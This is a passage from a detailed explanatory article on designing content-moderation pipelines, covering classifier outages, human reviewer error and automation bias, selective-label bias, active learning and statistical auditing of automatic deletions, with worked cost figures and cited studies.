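Sooner or later the language model will be unavailable for an hour. About 1,670 doubtful posts will arrive in that time, ten times as many as the model normally sends to moderators in an hour, so sending them all to people is impractical. The remaining options are to hold, publish or delete them.

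With the values used earlier, the rule for holding posts is to hold any whose probability of a violation is above 20%. The platform should therefore hold the roughly 420 posts scoring from 0.80 to 0.99, of which 70% violate the rules, and publish the 1,250 scoring from 0.30 to 0.80, of which 17% do. Once the model is working again, it can check both groups within minutes. Deleting the higher-scoring group would do an average of 6 reviews' worth of harm per post, far more than an hour's delay would. If the outage lasts until the next day, the platform should start publishing the less risky held posts or bring in more moderators.

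An outage of the small classifier is harder to cover. The language model would have to read about 42,000 posts an hour, as many as it normally gets in a day. This would cost only $42 an hour, but the vendor may not allow the traffic. Perplexity, for instance, limited Rao and Callison-Burch to 10 requests a second for its decision model, and the example platform averages 12. Only 2% of unscreened posts violate the rules, so publishing is the right default. The blocklist can keep running during the outage, and the classifier can score the backlog afterwards.

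Defaults should differ by category. A link to malicious software can do serious damage within minutes, so a platform might hold all links from new accounts while the checks are down. Deleting by default makes sense only where a missed violation is so much worse than a wrong removal that even a weak suspicion justifies deletion.

Partial failures are easier to overlook than full outages. A request can hang, as two did in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests of one DeepSeek model, or a model can return an answer the software cannot read. If the software records a missing score as zero, the post goes onto the site and nobody notices. The system should record "no verdict" as a separate outcome, retry once, and then apply the same default as in a full outage. A team can check this by switching off one stage at a time in a test copy of the system and seeing where the posts end up.

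## Getting sound decisions from human reviewers

The costs given so far for the example platform's policies assume that reviewers never make mistakes. Under one of these policies, the classifier deletes everything scoring 0.99 or more, and people review the 10,000 posts between 0.80 and 0.99, of which 3,000 are permitted and 7,000 break the rules. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, on both permitted and violating posts, they delete 300 of the permitted posts and leave up 700 of the violating ones. Wrong removals rise from 120 to 420 a day, violations caught fall from 12,880 to 12,180, and the total cost rises from 83,600 to 96,600.

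Review is still worth paying for here. Deleting all these posts unread would bring the total to 133,600, and reviewers do better than that if they are right more than about 62% of the time.

The same error rate does far more damage at lower scores, where most posts are permitted. Of the 30,000 posts scoring between 0.30 and 0.80, 25,000 are permitted, and reviewers would wrongly delete 2,500 of them. Extending review down to 0.30 had the lowest total cost, 63,600, when reviewers never erred. With these errors, its total cost is 131,600, and the extra reviews would be worth doing only if reviewers were right more than 96% of the time. Having a second reviewer confirm each removal would cut wrong removals in this range to 250, but publishing all 30,000 posts unread would still have a slightly lower total cost. Real reviewers probably make fewer mistakes on plainly harmless posts, so a platform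 should measure their error rate in each score range before deciding which scores to send for review.

### When a reviewer only confirms the model

Human reviewers can correct a model's mistakes only if they sometimes disagree with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and in monitoring tasks, this bias has led people to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on the system's wrong advice. The strength of the bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people must answer for their decisions. *Power Echoes* (2026) cites earlier research in which moderators' judgments came to match the algorithm's suggestions closely.

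Suppose the moderation tool shows "remove" beside each of the 10,000 posts, and reviewers accept this without thinking half the time. Wrong removals rise to 1,770 and the total cost to 120,100. But violations caught also rise, to 12,530, because reviewers never leave a violation up when they automatically accept "remove". A manager who tracked only violations caught would think the team had improved.

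The share of the model's mistakes that reviewers overturn is a more useful measure. On these posts, careful reviewers reverse 2,700 of the 3,000 wrong suggestions, while inattentive reviewers reverse only 1,350. A platform can measure this by adding posts whose correct answer it already knows to reviewers' queues, some of them with a wrong suggestion. The newspaper's match comment, marked "remove", would be a good test post.

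### What to show beside the post

In experiments, telling reviewers more about the model's verdict has often done little to improve their decisions, and has sometimes made them worse.

Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *ComplLLM*, asked 232 people recruited online to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. Participants always saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators, and the researchers varied what else appeared. With only that verdict, participants matched the majority of all annotators 49.8% of the time, about the same as chance. When a trained model's prediction was added, accuracy was 48.2%. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when participants saw short cues that the group tended to miss, which a language model had picked out of the conversation. In theory the prediction was about as informative as the cues, so participants probably could not tell when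 to trust it. For the match comment, a useful cue would be "the slur is in reported speech".

A single AI suggestion with a rationale can mislead people when it is wrong. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people in Germany report illegal posts on an imitation social network and choose the legal provision each post broke. One group of 150 worked unaided, another saw one suggested provision with a rationale, and the third saw arguments for and against several provisions. When the AI was wrong, 46% of those with the single suggestion chose correctly, compared with 74% of those with the arguments. Plausible mistakes, such as suggesting incitement instead of hate speech, misled people most.

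When the AI was right, participants given the single suggestion did slightly better (86.7% against 82.0%), though the difference could be chance. They were also faster, with a median time of 204 seconds against 236. Taken at face value, these figures mean the arguments work better once the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven, and the example's classifier is wrong on 30% of the posts in this review band. However, the participants were ordinary users choosing a legal category, which is not quite what moderators do. The arguments did not make participants more lenient. When the suggested provision was too broad, 92% of those given the arguments chose a severe penalty, against 82% of those given the single suggestion, but this difference was not statistically significant.

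Showing reviewers evidence without a verdict seems safer than showing them the AI's verdict as well. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that people checking facts with an AI assistant relied on it too much when they saw its label, confidence and explanation. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. For a moderator, the equivalent evidence would be the thread, the article above it and the text of the relevant rule.

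Highlighting is a popular compromise, and the TSPA suggests marking points of concern to help with manual review. But the highlights come from the same model that may have misclassified the post. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined one common method and found that, on harmless comments the model had flagged, the method sometimes highlighted a single swear word or piece of political jargon that was not toxic in context. On the match comment, it would probably highlight the slur and draw the reviewer's attention away from "called our keeper". Such highlights may not help people spot errors at all. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) cite an earlier paper titled *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*.

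Written explanations can help reviewers if they are correct. *BiasX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) had 454 crowdworkers judge 30 posts, 20 of which a classifier had got wrong. Explanations written by experts, which spelled out the stereotype a post implied or why it was harmless, raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on subtly toxic posts and by 7.7 on posts that only looked toxic. Explanations from GPT-3.5 raised accuracy on the subtly toxic posts by only 2.4 points, because 40% of the explanations were wrong. When GPT-3.5 wrongly explained why one toxic post was harmless, 39.8% of participants who saw the explanation judged the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of those who saw no explanation. Current models would make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers would have even less reason to doubt their explanations.

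Explanations also take time to read and think about. In the same experiment, the median time per post rose from 10.6 seconds to about 15. For a reviewer who handles 500 posts a day, an extra 4 or 5 seconds per post adds up to nearly 40 minutes.

The format of an explanation seems to matter for working moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that moderators often ignored generic explanations, which did not affect their speed, while structured ones cut decision time by 7.4%. At that rate, a reviewer who judges 500 posts a day could judge 540, but faster decisions are not necessarily correct. *MoMoE* (2025), a system that combines several models, shows moderators whether consensus among the models is high or low, so that they know when to step in. Its developers checked 120 of its explanations and found that all of them matched the system's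 record of its own decision, but an explanation can match that record even when the decision is wrong.

On this evidence, a sensible default is to show reviewers the post, its context and the rule, and to reveal the model's verdict only after they have recorded a decision. This is an inference, mostly from experiments with lay people, so a platform should test it on its own moderators.

### A second reviewer for disputed posts

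If the verdict is hidden from reviewers, the model can also serve as an independent check. Suppose a language model classifies the same 10,000 posts, is also right 90% of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the reviewers. It will disagree with the reviewers on 1,800 posts. If a second reviewer settles those, mistakes fall from 1,000 to 280.

| 10,000 posts scoring 0.80 to 0.99 go to | Wrong removals | Violations caught | Reviews per day | Total cost |
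|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who never err | 120 | 12,880 | 10,000 | 83,600 |
| Reviewers right 90% of the time | 420 | 12,180 | 10,000 | 96,600 |
| The same, with a second reviewer on disputed posts | 204 | 12,684 | 11,800 | 89,140 |

The extra reviews and model calls cost 1,900 and prevent harm worth 9,360. About four more reviewers could do the work. Having two people judge every post, with a third to break ties, would be just as accurate, but it would take 11,800 extra reviews, which would cost more than the harm they prevent.

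The estimate is generous, because disputed posts are harder to judge than average. If second reviewers were right on only 70% of them, the harm prevented would fall to 4,680, still well above the cost. If they did no better than chance, the extra reviews would achieve nothing. The reviewer and the model may also make the same mistake, in which case no dispute arises and nobody checks the post again. This is more likely when the first reviewer is shown the model's verdict.

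### Disagreement as a sign of an unclear rule

If two reviewers are each right with probability *a* and err independently, they disagree on a fraction 2*a*(1 − *a*) of posts, which is 18% at 90% accuracy. When reviewers disagree much more on one kind of post than on others, the rule for that kind of post is often the cause.

Suppose reviewers disagree on 10% of threats but on 40% of comments that quote a slur. The policy may not specify whether quoting a slur is a violation. A platform can test this by giving the same reviewers the same posts a few weeks later. If each reviewer repeats their earlier decision but they still disagree with each other, they are reading the rule differently. If they contradict their earlier decisions, they may be tired or rushed, or the post may be ambiguous.

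Kivlichan and colleagues point out that more training data won't settle such differences. Rewriting the guideline might, and if the new wording is better, a fresh group of reviewers should disagree less about the same posts.

Majority voting, which the TSPA mentions as a way to reduce the effect of wrong labels, can hide disagreement between reviewers. A vote of two to one produces the same label as a vote of three to none, so the platform should store the individual votes. The outcome may also depend on who is on shift. Zhang and colleagues found that participants' accuracy varied greatly with their political views, and that more liberal participants were more accurate. But the researchers judged accuracy by their own definition of toxicity, so part of the gap may be disagreement with that definition.

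### Context, time, language and escalation

Reviewers need the relevant rule as well as the thread and the article. A large platform's rulebook may contain hundreds of detailed policies, so the tool should show reviewers the few that could apply.

A reviewer who judges 500 posts in an eight-hour day has just under a minute for each. At two minutes per post, the 10,000 posts would need about 40 reviewers instead of 20. If the extra minute raised accuracy from 90% to 95%, it would prevent harm worth 6,500 but cost 10,000, so it makes little sense for every post. The extra time is more worthwhile on the 1,800 disputed posts, where a careful reading is most likely to change the decision. A daily quota that rewards speed will push reviewers to agree with the model instead of reading carefully, since agreeing is the quickest way to clear a queue.

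Reviewers should also know the language of a post and preferably the place it comes from. The TSPA notes that platforms often base reviewers in a few large hubs, which can tilt decisions towards the views common there. Somebody in another country may speak fluent English and still not know that "the steward" at a football ground is the person who deals with abusive fans. Some languages have hardly any reviewers. In a simulation from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, the staffing that platforms reported was enough to meaningfully reduce exposure to hateful tweets in English, French and German, but it left Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese effectively unmoderated. Machine translation can fill part of the gap, though it may lose the slang and irony that these decisions depend on.

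A platform can find out how often reviewers err by having other people judge some of the decided posts again without seeing the first decision or the model's score. A checker who knows the first decision may just confirm it, as a reviewer may confirm a model's. The TSPA observes that organisations usually rely less on automation for quality checks, because these checks act as a safety net and automating them makes serious problems more likely to go unnoticed.

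When two reviewers read a post correctly but disagree about what the rule requires, the post should go to the people who write the policy, because a third reviewer's opinion would settle only that case. The review tool can offer a button labeled "the rule doesn't say" beside "remove" and "keep". For the match comment, policy staff might decide that people may spell out a slur when they report abuse, and then add the comment to the guidelines as an example. Reviewers and the language model can then follow the same wording.

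### Deciding in advance where the model may act alone

Moderators can also judge the model before posts arrive. Lai and colleagues propose *conditional delegation*, in which people specify the cases where they trust a model, and it acts alone only in those cases. In their version, a person writes a list of keywords, and the system acts on a comment if it contains one of them and the model also predicts that it is toxic. Reddit's AutoModerator can report or delete every comment that contains a listed word, but it doesn't also check a model's prediction.

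Lai and colleagues trained a model on about 70,000 Wikipedia comments and recruited 240 crowdworkers to write rules for reporting toxic comments. Half wrote rules for 23,000 other Wikipedia comments, and half for 22,000 Reddit comments, on which the model performed worse, with an F1 of about 0.6 instead of 0.8. All participants could search for a word and read the comments that contained it. In each half, 30 people saw no predictions and wrote plain keyword rules. Another 30 saw the model's prediction for each comment, 30 more also saw highlights on the words behind it, and the last 30 saw all this plus a list of the 15 words the model relied on most often. Everyone had to write at least ten rules, and earned a bonus of 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules reported but lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones.

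On both sites, the model was more precise when participants delegated comments to it than when it acted alone on every comment. On Wikipedia, delegation also beat plain keyword rules. For example, it would make no sense to report every comment containing "you", but the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary address, so participants could safely leave those comments to it.

On Reddit, delegation was no better than plain keywords, and the combined rules of the people who saw the list of 15 words were less precise than the plain keyword rules. The list included a common swear word that was a good sign of abuse on Wikipedia but that Reddit users often wrote harmlessly, and many participants adopted it. People can evidently defer to a model too readily when they write rules for it, as they do when they review its decisions.

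The participants were not moderators, and most wrote only about ten rules in roughly ten minutes. People who know their own community might do better. The experiment measured the rules' precision and coverage but ignored toxic comments that no rule matched. Still, the model did need some limit. When the researchers let a version of it report comments in one Reddit community, the moderators asked them to switch it off because of its false alarms.

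A keyword rule would not prevent the deletion of the match comment, because delegating comments that contain the slur would give the model exactly the texts in which quotation can mislead it. The platform could also set other conditions. For example, it might allow automatic deletion of English comments that score above 0.99, but never in a group where people discuss abuse they have received, and never when "called" or "said" comes just before the slur. Moderators would need to recheck these rules whenever the model or the community changed.

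### The strain of reading abuse

How much to automate also depends on how the work affects reviewers. Lai and colleagues cite research on the emotional labour of volunteer moderators, and see the risk of burnout as a reason for more automation. Under the policy with 90% accurate reviewers, each of the 20 reviewers reads about 350 violating posts a day. If they also had to review the posts scoring 0.99 or more, the team would read another 5,880 violations a day to save 108 permitted posts from removal, and would leave up 588 of those violations by mistake.

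*HateBuffer* (2025) instead tested softening the material by anonymizing the targets of hate speech and paraphrasing the offensive words. This did not significantly reduce participants' accuracy or recall, so a platform may be able to protect reviewers somewhat without making their decisions worse. The result does not show how many moderators suffer lasting harm, or how much such a tool would prevent. Reviewers would also need a way to see the original, because a paraphrase of the match comment could hide that its author is quoting.

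The cost rule can roughly account for this strain. If a platform judges that the harm to its staff doubles the true cost of a review, from 1 to 2, the review band shrinks from probabilities of 0.10–0.95 to 0.20–0.90 (raw scores of about 0.57–0.97). The cost should probably vary by category, since an hour of graphic threats is worse than an hour of mild insults. Exact copies of threats that a moderator has already removed are the best candidates for automatic deletion, because reviewing them again would hurt someone and almost never change the decision. For new threats, where a mistake in either direction can be serious, keeping human review is better, with the work shared among more people on shorter shifts.

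## Sampling decisions for retraining and for measuring errors

A platform can retrain its classifier on reviewers' decisions and estimate the classifier's error rate from how often reviewers overrule it. If these decisions are the only labels, both the training data and the error estimate are biased, because the platform used the classifier to select which posts reviewers saw.

### Why the review queue is a biased sample

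Suppose the example platform has enough reviewers for every post scoring from 0.30 to 0.99, and they never make mistakes. The classifier deletes the 6,000 posts above that range and publishes the 954,000 below it, and nobody labels either group. The platform's records will show no wrong decisions, although every day the classifier wrongly deletes 120 posts and misses 2,120 violations.

Such a gap can be large in practice. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 27 of them to be unsafe under its rules. Bluesky's own moderation service had flagged only six of the 1,000, all correctly. Anyone who checked only flagged posts would have found no mistakes. (The paper puts the service's recall at 12%, though six out of 27 would be 22%. Either way, it missed most of the violations.)

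Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a decision system come from the same system that people want to improve. For example, a court that detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released.

The usual correction for a biased sample weights each labelled case by one divided by its chance of getting a label. If reviewers read one in ten posts of some kind, each post they read counts ten times. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains why standard corrections often fail here. A post scoring 0.995 on the example platform has no chance of reaching a reviewer, so there is no label to weight. *Identification and Inference for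 Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can determine an algorithm's performance exactly only under assumptions that include "strict overlap", roughly, that every kind of case has some chance of a label.

Platforms can check their decisions more easily than courts can. A court can't release defendants at random to see what they do, but a platform can show a reviewer any post, including one it has already deleted. It only has to give every post a small, known chance of being selected for review.

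Without such a sample, retraining can make the classifier's errors worse. The TSPA describes a feedback loop in which a biased model sends more of a certain kind of content to review, and the extra labels reinforce that bias. The effect is strongest when a platform counts automatic deletions as confirmed violations. The 120 posts wrongly deleted each day, some of them like the match comment, would then become training examples of abuse, although no person had read them.

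Labels from the queue can also arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies language models that pass some cases to experts, in a setting where a label becomes available only after the case has waited in the queue. The wait may therefore be longest during a surge of new slang or a new kind of abuse, when a platform most needs the labels.

### The active learning loop

Active learning, in which a platform chooses the posts whose labels will most improve its classifier, usually runs as a repeated cycle:

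1. Draw a large random batch of fresh posts and score them with the current classifier.
2. Select a few thousand posts for labelling.
3. Have trained moderators label them without seeing the scores.
4. Retrain the classifier on the old and new labels together.
5. Test it on a fixed random set of posts that never enters the training data.

The retrained classifier's scores may be too high because the selected posts contain a high proportion of violations. The platform therefore has to recalibrate the scores on a random sample before release.

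The test set must be random too. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, tested hate-speech models on Nigerian tweets. Average precision reached 83–90% on test sets rich in hateful posts, but was 34% on a random sample of about 30,000 tweets. Part of the drop occurred because average precision depends on prevalence, and only 0.16% of the random tweets were hateful. But moderators would face similarly low prevalence in practice. The random sample contained only about 48 hateful tweets, so small differences between models on such a set may be due to chance.

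A fixed set also becomes less representative of current posts as people's language changes. The platform can keep the old set to compare versions of the classifier and label a new random set every few months to see how the latest version handles current posts.

Attackers can also exploit retraining on fresh traffic. The TSPA describes spammers who post many harmless messages containing a word typical of their spam, so that the next model no longer treats the word as suspicious. A test set collected before the attack can reveal the damage.

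### Which posts to label

The score range from which a platform draws its labels determines which mistakes it can find. For the example platform, the table shows what 2,000 labels would contain on average.

| 2,000 posts drawn at random from | Violations | Missed violations (below 0.30) | Wrong deletions (0.99 and above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 40 | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| Scores from 0.30 to 0.80 | 333 | 0 | 0 |
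| Scores of 0.80 and above | 1,610 | 0 | 15 |

*Uncertainty sampling* selects the posts with scores closest to 0.5, as a review queue can. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated it by hiding the labels of existing datasets and revealing them 50 at a time. On Wikipedia comments of which 5% were abusive, a small language model reached an F1 of 0.855 with at most 2,000 labels, compared with 0.807 when trained on all 20,000. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting abusive comments, which made the training set more balanced. It performed better than random selection and two methods designed to select varied comments.

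Kirk and colleagues caution that the abuse in their data was mostly explicit, which may have made it easy to learn from few examples. They also note that posts a model classifies with low confidence may take people longer to label. Uncertainty sampling alone leaves out the classifier's confident mistakes and may repeatedly select posts on which people disagree.

*Sampling above a threshold* quickly finds violations, along with false alarms that the classifier scored highly. Tonneau and colleagues did this for 25 rounds, each time labelling 100 tweets from the top 10% of scores and retraining the model. About a quarter of the labelled tweets were hateful, and 72.5% of the hateful ones contained none of the researchers' hate-related keywords. That share was 7.5% when they searched by keyword and about 94% in the random sample, so the high-scoring tweets still over-represented hate that used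 familiar vocabulary. The method cannot find violations that the classifier gives low scores.

A platform can find some of the violations it overlooked by searching for posts similar to known violations. Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 unflagged Bluesky posts most similar in meaning to flagged ones and judged 34.6% of them unsafe. Such posts are useful training examples, but they can't be used to estimate how many violations the platform misses in total, and the search wouldn't find a new kind of abuse that resembles nothing already flagged.

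*Diversity sampling* groups similar posts and takes a few from each group, so that no single topic or dialect uses up the labels. On a platform where 98% of posts are permitted, most groups will contain harmless posts. Grouping by topic may also put a post that quotes a slur together with one that directs it at someone, and the sample may then include only one of them.

Some systems choose examples for both variety and uncertainty. Google Research (2025) published one such method in August. According to a summary by the blogger joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, a language model first labels a large pool of examples. Clustering then finds where examples with opposite labels overlap, and experts label the examples there. The claimed reduction in training data is up to 10,000-fold. Experts would still not see examples that the language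 model mislabels far from any overlap.

*Random sampling* can find every kind of mistake, but it wastes most of its labels on harmless posts. It works best as a fixed share of a mix of sampling methods. Lykouris and Weng object that setting aside reviewers for separate labelling wastes their time when the main queue is long. But their preferred algorithm picks posts whose labels will help the classifier, so its sample cannot directly measure the error rate across all posts.

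Active learning also takes effort to run. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) surveyed people who work on language technology, and respondents expected active learning to remain relevant alongside large language models. The main obstacles were complicated set-up, uncertain savings and poor tools, much the same as in a survey over 15 years earlier. A small forum might do nearly as well by labelling a few hundred posts from each score range every month.

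### OpenAI's 2022 pipeline

In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in unusual detail one such mixture, used for OpenAI's moderation service in 2022. OpenAI needed it because some violations were extremely rare. Only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats, so a random sample of 2,000 prompts would usually have included none.

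The pipeline drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked any personal information it detected, and scored the texts with the latest model. Three selection methods then ran in parallel. One chose texts at random, one chose randomly among texts scoring above a threshold in some category, and one chose texts with scores closest to 0.5.

OpenAI then combined the three selections and reweighted them using metadata, with each group's weight proportional to the square root of its size. If one group had 10,000 candidates and another had 100, sampling in proportion to size would take 100 texts from the large group for every one from the small. Square-root weights reduce that ratio to 10 to 1, so small groups make up more of the sample without dominating it.

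To test active learning, Markov and colleagues trained a model on 6,000 public examples and improved it over three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 production texts, selected about 2,000 for labelling, and added them to the training data. They ran the procedure once with active learning and once with random selection. About 40% of the actively selected texts violated at least one rule, compared with 3.4% of the randomly selected ones. For hate, the shares were 3.09% and 0.17%, which is about 62 examples per round with active learning and three with random selection.

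Markov and colleagues report that the models trained on actively selected texts also improved more in every category, by up to ten times as much in the rare ones. The size of that gain is less certain than the rise in the number of violations found, because the validation set had only about 5,500 production texts. If these were drawn at random, only about two would have been hateful threats. The experiment also compared the whole mixture of selection methods with random selection, so it does not show how much each method contributed.

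Staff found other mistakes only by deliberately trying to make the model fail. For instance, it gave high hate scores to texts containing "#", probably because many of its hateful examples came from academic collections of tweets. OpenAI had not tried diversity sampling, because of the computing it required. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English.

OpenAI still used active learning for its 2024 moderation model, but it does not appear to have published its newer selection rules or an updated comparison with random sampling.

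### Auditing what nobody reviewed

A platform can skew its training data as much as it likes if that helps the classifier, but to measure errors it needs a random sample of the automatic deletions and another of the posts that the classifier cleared.

On the example platform, suppose auditors judge 400 of the day's 6,000 automatic deletions. On average they find eight permitted posts, an error rate of 2%. The 95% margin of error for a rate *p* in a sample of *n* posts is about

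1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*),

which here is 1.4 percentage points. The true rate probably lies between 0.6% and 3.4%, or about 40 to 200 wrong deletions a day. (The Wilson interval, which works better when errors are few, runs from 1.0% to 3.9%.) The cost rule favours automatic deletion as long as fewer than 5% of deletions are wrong, so 400 posts are enough to support the policy. Halving the margin would take 1,600.

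Missed violations are much harder to count. If auditors read 10,000 of the 954,000 posts scoring below 0.30, they would find about 22 violations. Each represents roughly 95 in the day's traffic, which gives an estimate of 2,100 misses a day. The margin of error on the 22 is about nine either way, so the true number of misses is probably between 1,200 and 3,000. Reading 10,000 posts takes 20 reviewers a day, but the platform can spread the work over a month at about 330 posts a day. A sample of 400 would usually contain one violation or none.

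Rarer categories need even larger samples. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* used 540,000 labelled tweets to estimate that people posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in eight languages on one day in 2022, with a margin of error of roughly 10%. For violent hate, the estimate was 11,000 tweets, with a margin of about 35%. The researchers collected the tweets ten minutes after posting. A sample taken months later would have missed tweets that had since disappeared.

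Auditors can get the same precision from fewer posts by sampling risky ones more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose 54,000 of the low-scoring posts score from 0.10 to 0.30 and contain 1,500 of the missed violations, while the other 900,000 contain 620. Auditors can then read 1,400 posts from the riskier group and 3,800 from the rest, for a total of 5,200 reviews instead of 10,000. Each violation they find in the riskier group counts as about 39, and each one in the other group as about 237. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the two or three violations they are likely to find in the larger group.

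Pinterest samples posts daily to estimate what share of all views went to violating content, according to Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A post's chance of selection grows with its views and its risk score, and a small constant gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance. At the same labelling budget, using the risk score raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. The estimate corrects for the unequal chances of selection, so if the risk model gets worse, it becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

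Weighting a sample too heavily by risk makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, and the confidence interval became 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A few low-risk posts carried very large weights, so the estimate depended on whether one of them happened to be a violation.

### When a language model does the auditing

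Pinterest has a language model label the sampled content, which cuts the cost by more than 90%. But when violations are rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose a language model catches 90% of the violations among the example's low-scoring posts and wrongly flags 0.2% of the permitted ones. In a sample of 10,000, it flags about 40 posts, half of them by mistake, so the platform estimates 3,800 missed violations a day when the true number is 2,120.

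If *r* is the share of violations that the model catches and *f* the share of permitted posts that it wrongly flags, the Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate:

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*).

Here it gives (0.40% − 0.2%) ÷ (90% − 0.2%), or about 0.22%, which is right. The platform needs people's labels to estimate *r* and *f*, and Pinterest sends a random part of each sample to human reviewers for this purpose. In the example, reading all 40 flagged posts would also take people little time.

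The error rates of language models on such tasks can be far higher. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the language model Haiku labeled 1.25 million comments from news sites and wrongly flagged 18.8% of those that humans had labeled harmless. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "toxic". But in the example's audit, a false-alarm rate that high would mix the 22 real violations with nearly 1,900 false ones.

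### Why successful appeals are a poor measure

Appeals are an unreliable measure of how many removals are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those whose posts were removed. Suppose that each day, 12 of the 120 authors whose posts the example platform wrongly deleted appeal, and staff restore ten of the posts. Another 118 people appeal against correct deletions, and staff reject all of those appeals. Successful appeals then amount to about 0.2% of the 6,000 deletions, roughly a tenth of the true error rate of 2%. About 8% of appeals succeed, which is four times the true error rate.

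Both figures can change while the classifier stays the same. If the platform makes the appeal button easier to find, successful appeals may double. If organised groups flood the appeals process, a tactic the TSPA lists, the success rate will fall.

Appeals still help identify the kinds of mistakes the classifier makes. The TSPA recommends tracking trends in appeals because they provide feedback as users and their behaviour change. For example, ten restored posts that all quote a slur point to a specific fault, and they can be added to the training data. But appeals against removals provide no information about violations that stayed up. User reports reveal some of those, though at Pinterest the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

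### Signs of trouble after launch

The quickest way to notice a change is to watch the scores, which need no labels. On the example platform, 0.6% of posts normally score 0.99 or more. If that share rises to 1% overnight, the platform should rescore its fixed set of labelled posts. If those scores have moved too, the model or its software has changed. If they haven't, people are probably posting something different, perhaps because of a news event or a wave of spam.

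A jump in removals is also suspicious, especially if the removed posts share an ordinary word. In March 2021, Twitter suspended users for up to 12 hours for tweeting the word "Memphis", apparently because of a bug, according to the TSPA. A daily list of words that have become much more common among removed posts would reveal such a fault within hours.

A model's performance can differ greatly between languages and dialects, and overall figures don't show this. Tonneau and colleagues tested a model trained on English-language posts, mostly American. It had scored 84% in average precision on similar posts, but it scored 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets, many of them in English. If a dialect accounts for 3% of automatic deletions, a sample of 400 deletions contains only about 12 posts in that dialect. The platform should therefore draw a separate sample for each large language or dialect, and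 look out for groups whose appeals succeed unusually often.

Some failures don't show up in any of these measures. When people invent a new insult, for example, the classifier may give it low scores from the start, so removals and score totals hardly change. A series of user reports about low-scoring posts may reveal the problem, but otherwise only the random audit will.

Audits also need a rule for separating real changes from chance. Pinterest alerts a member of staff when a weekly average moves by more than the smallest change its sample can reliably detect. By the same method, if the example platform audited 400 deletions a day, it would have about an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the share of wrong deletions from 2% to 3% between one week and the next. Dobi and colleagues initially doubt sudden rises, because labelling errors tend to inflate estimates of rare violations. Before accepting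 that a rise is real, they have the same posts labelled again and send the ones that most affect the estimate to experts.

### When to switch automatic deletion off

A shift in the fixed test set's scores or a surge in deletions, such as 500 an hour on the example platform instead of the usual 250, justifies stopping automatic removal before anyone has labelled a sample. Exact copies of texts that moderators have already judged can be exempt from the stop, since otherwise a spam wave could cause the platform to stop removing spam automatically.

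For slower deterioration, the limit is the 5% rate of wrong deletions set by the cost rule. A cautious platform would act when the upper end of the audit's margin of error passes 5%, which takes at least 14 errors in a sample of 400. If the true error rate were still 2%, chance alone would produce that many errors about one day in 30. If the rate had reached 5%, the audit would find that many on more than nine days in ten. Checking a second sample of 400 before switching anything off would prevent most false alarms.

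If the errors come from one language or category, automatic deletion can stop there and continue elsewhere. For a small language, a useful minimum is 60 randomly chosen deletions with no errors, which gives roughly 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Until a language meets that standard, its high-scoring posts should go to human reviewers.

Switching off all automatic deletion would send 6,000 more posts a day to reviewers, enough work for 12 people. If the platform doesn't have those reviewers, it can hold the posts until someone has time, or have a language model check them first and send reviewers only those where it disagrees with the classifier. Publishing them all unread would be worse than deleting them unless about a third of the deletions were wrong.

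Once the platform confirms a fault, it should recheck everything the classifier has deleted since the last clean audit, because most people whose posts were deleted will never appeal. Meanwhile, the repaired classifier can mark the posts it would delete without deleting them, and reviewers who can't see the marks decide what happens to those posts. Automatic deletion can resume when the upper end of the margin of error, measured on a new random sample of the marked posts, is back below 5%.

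## Why moderation vendors advise against full automation

Several companies that supply moderation classifiers advise customers not to use them without human review. The cost rule is less strict. It allows the example platform's classifier to delete 6,000 posts a day without anyone reading them, because only about 2% of those deletions are wrong.

### What vendors tell their customers

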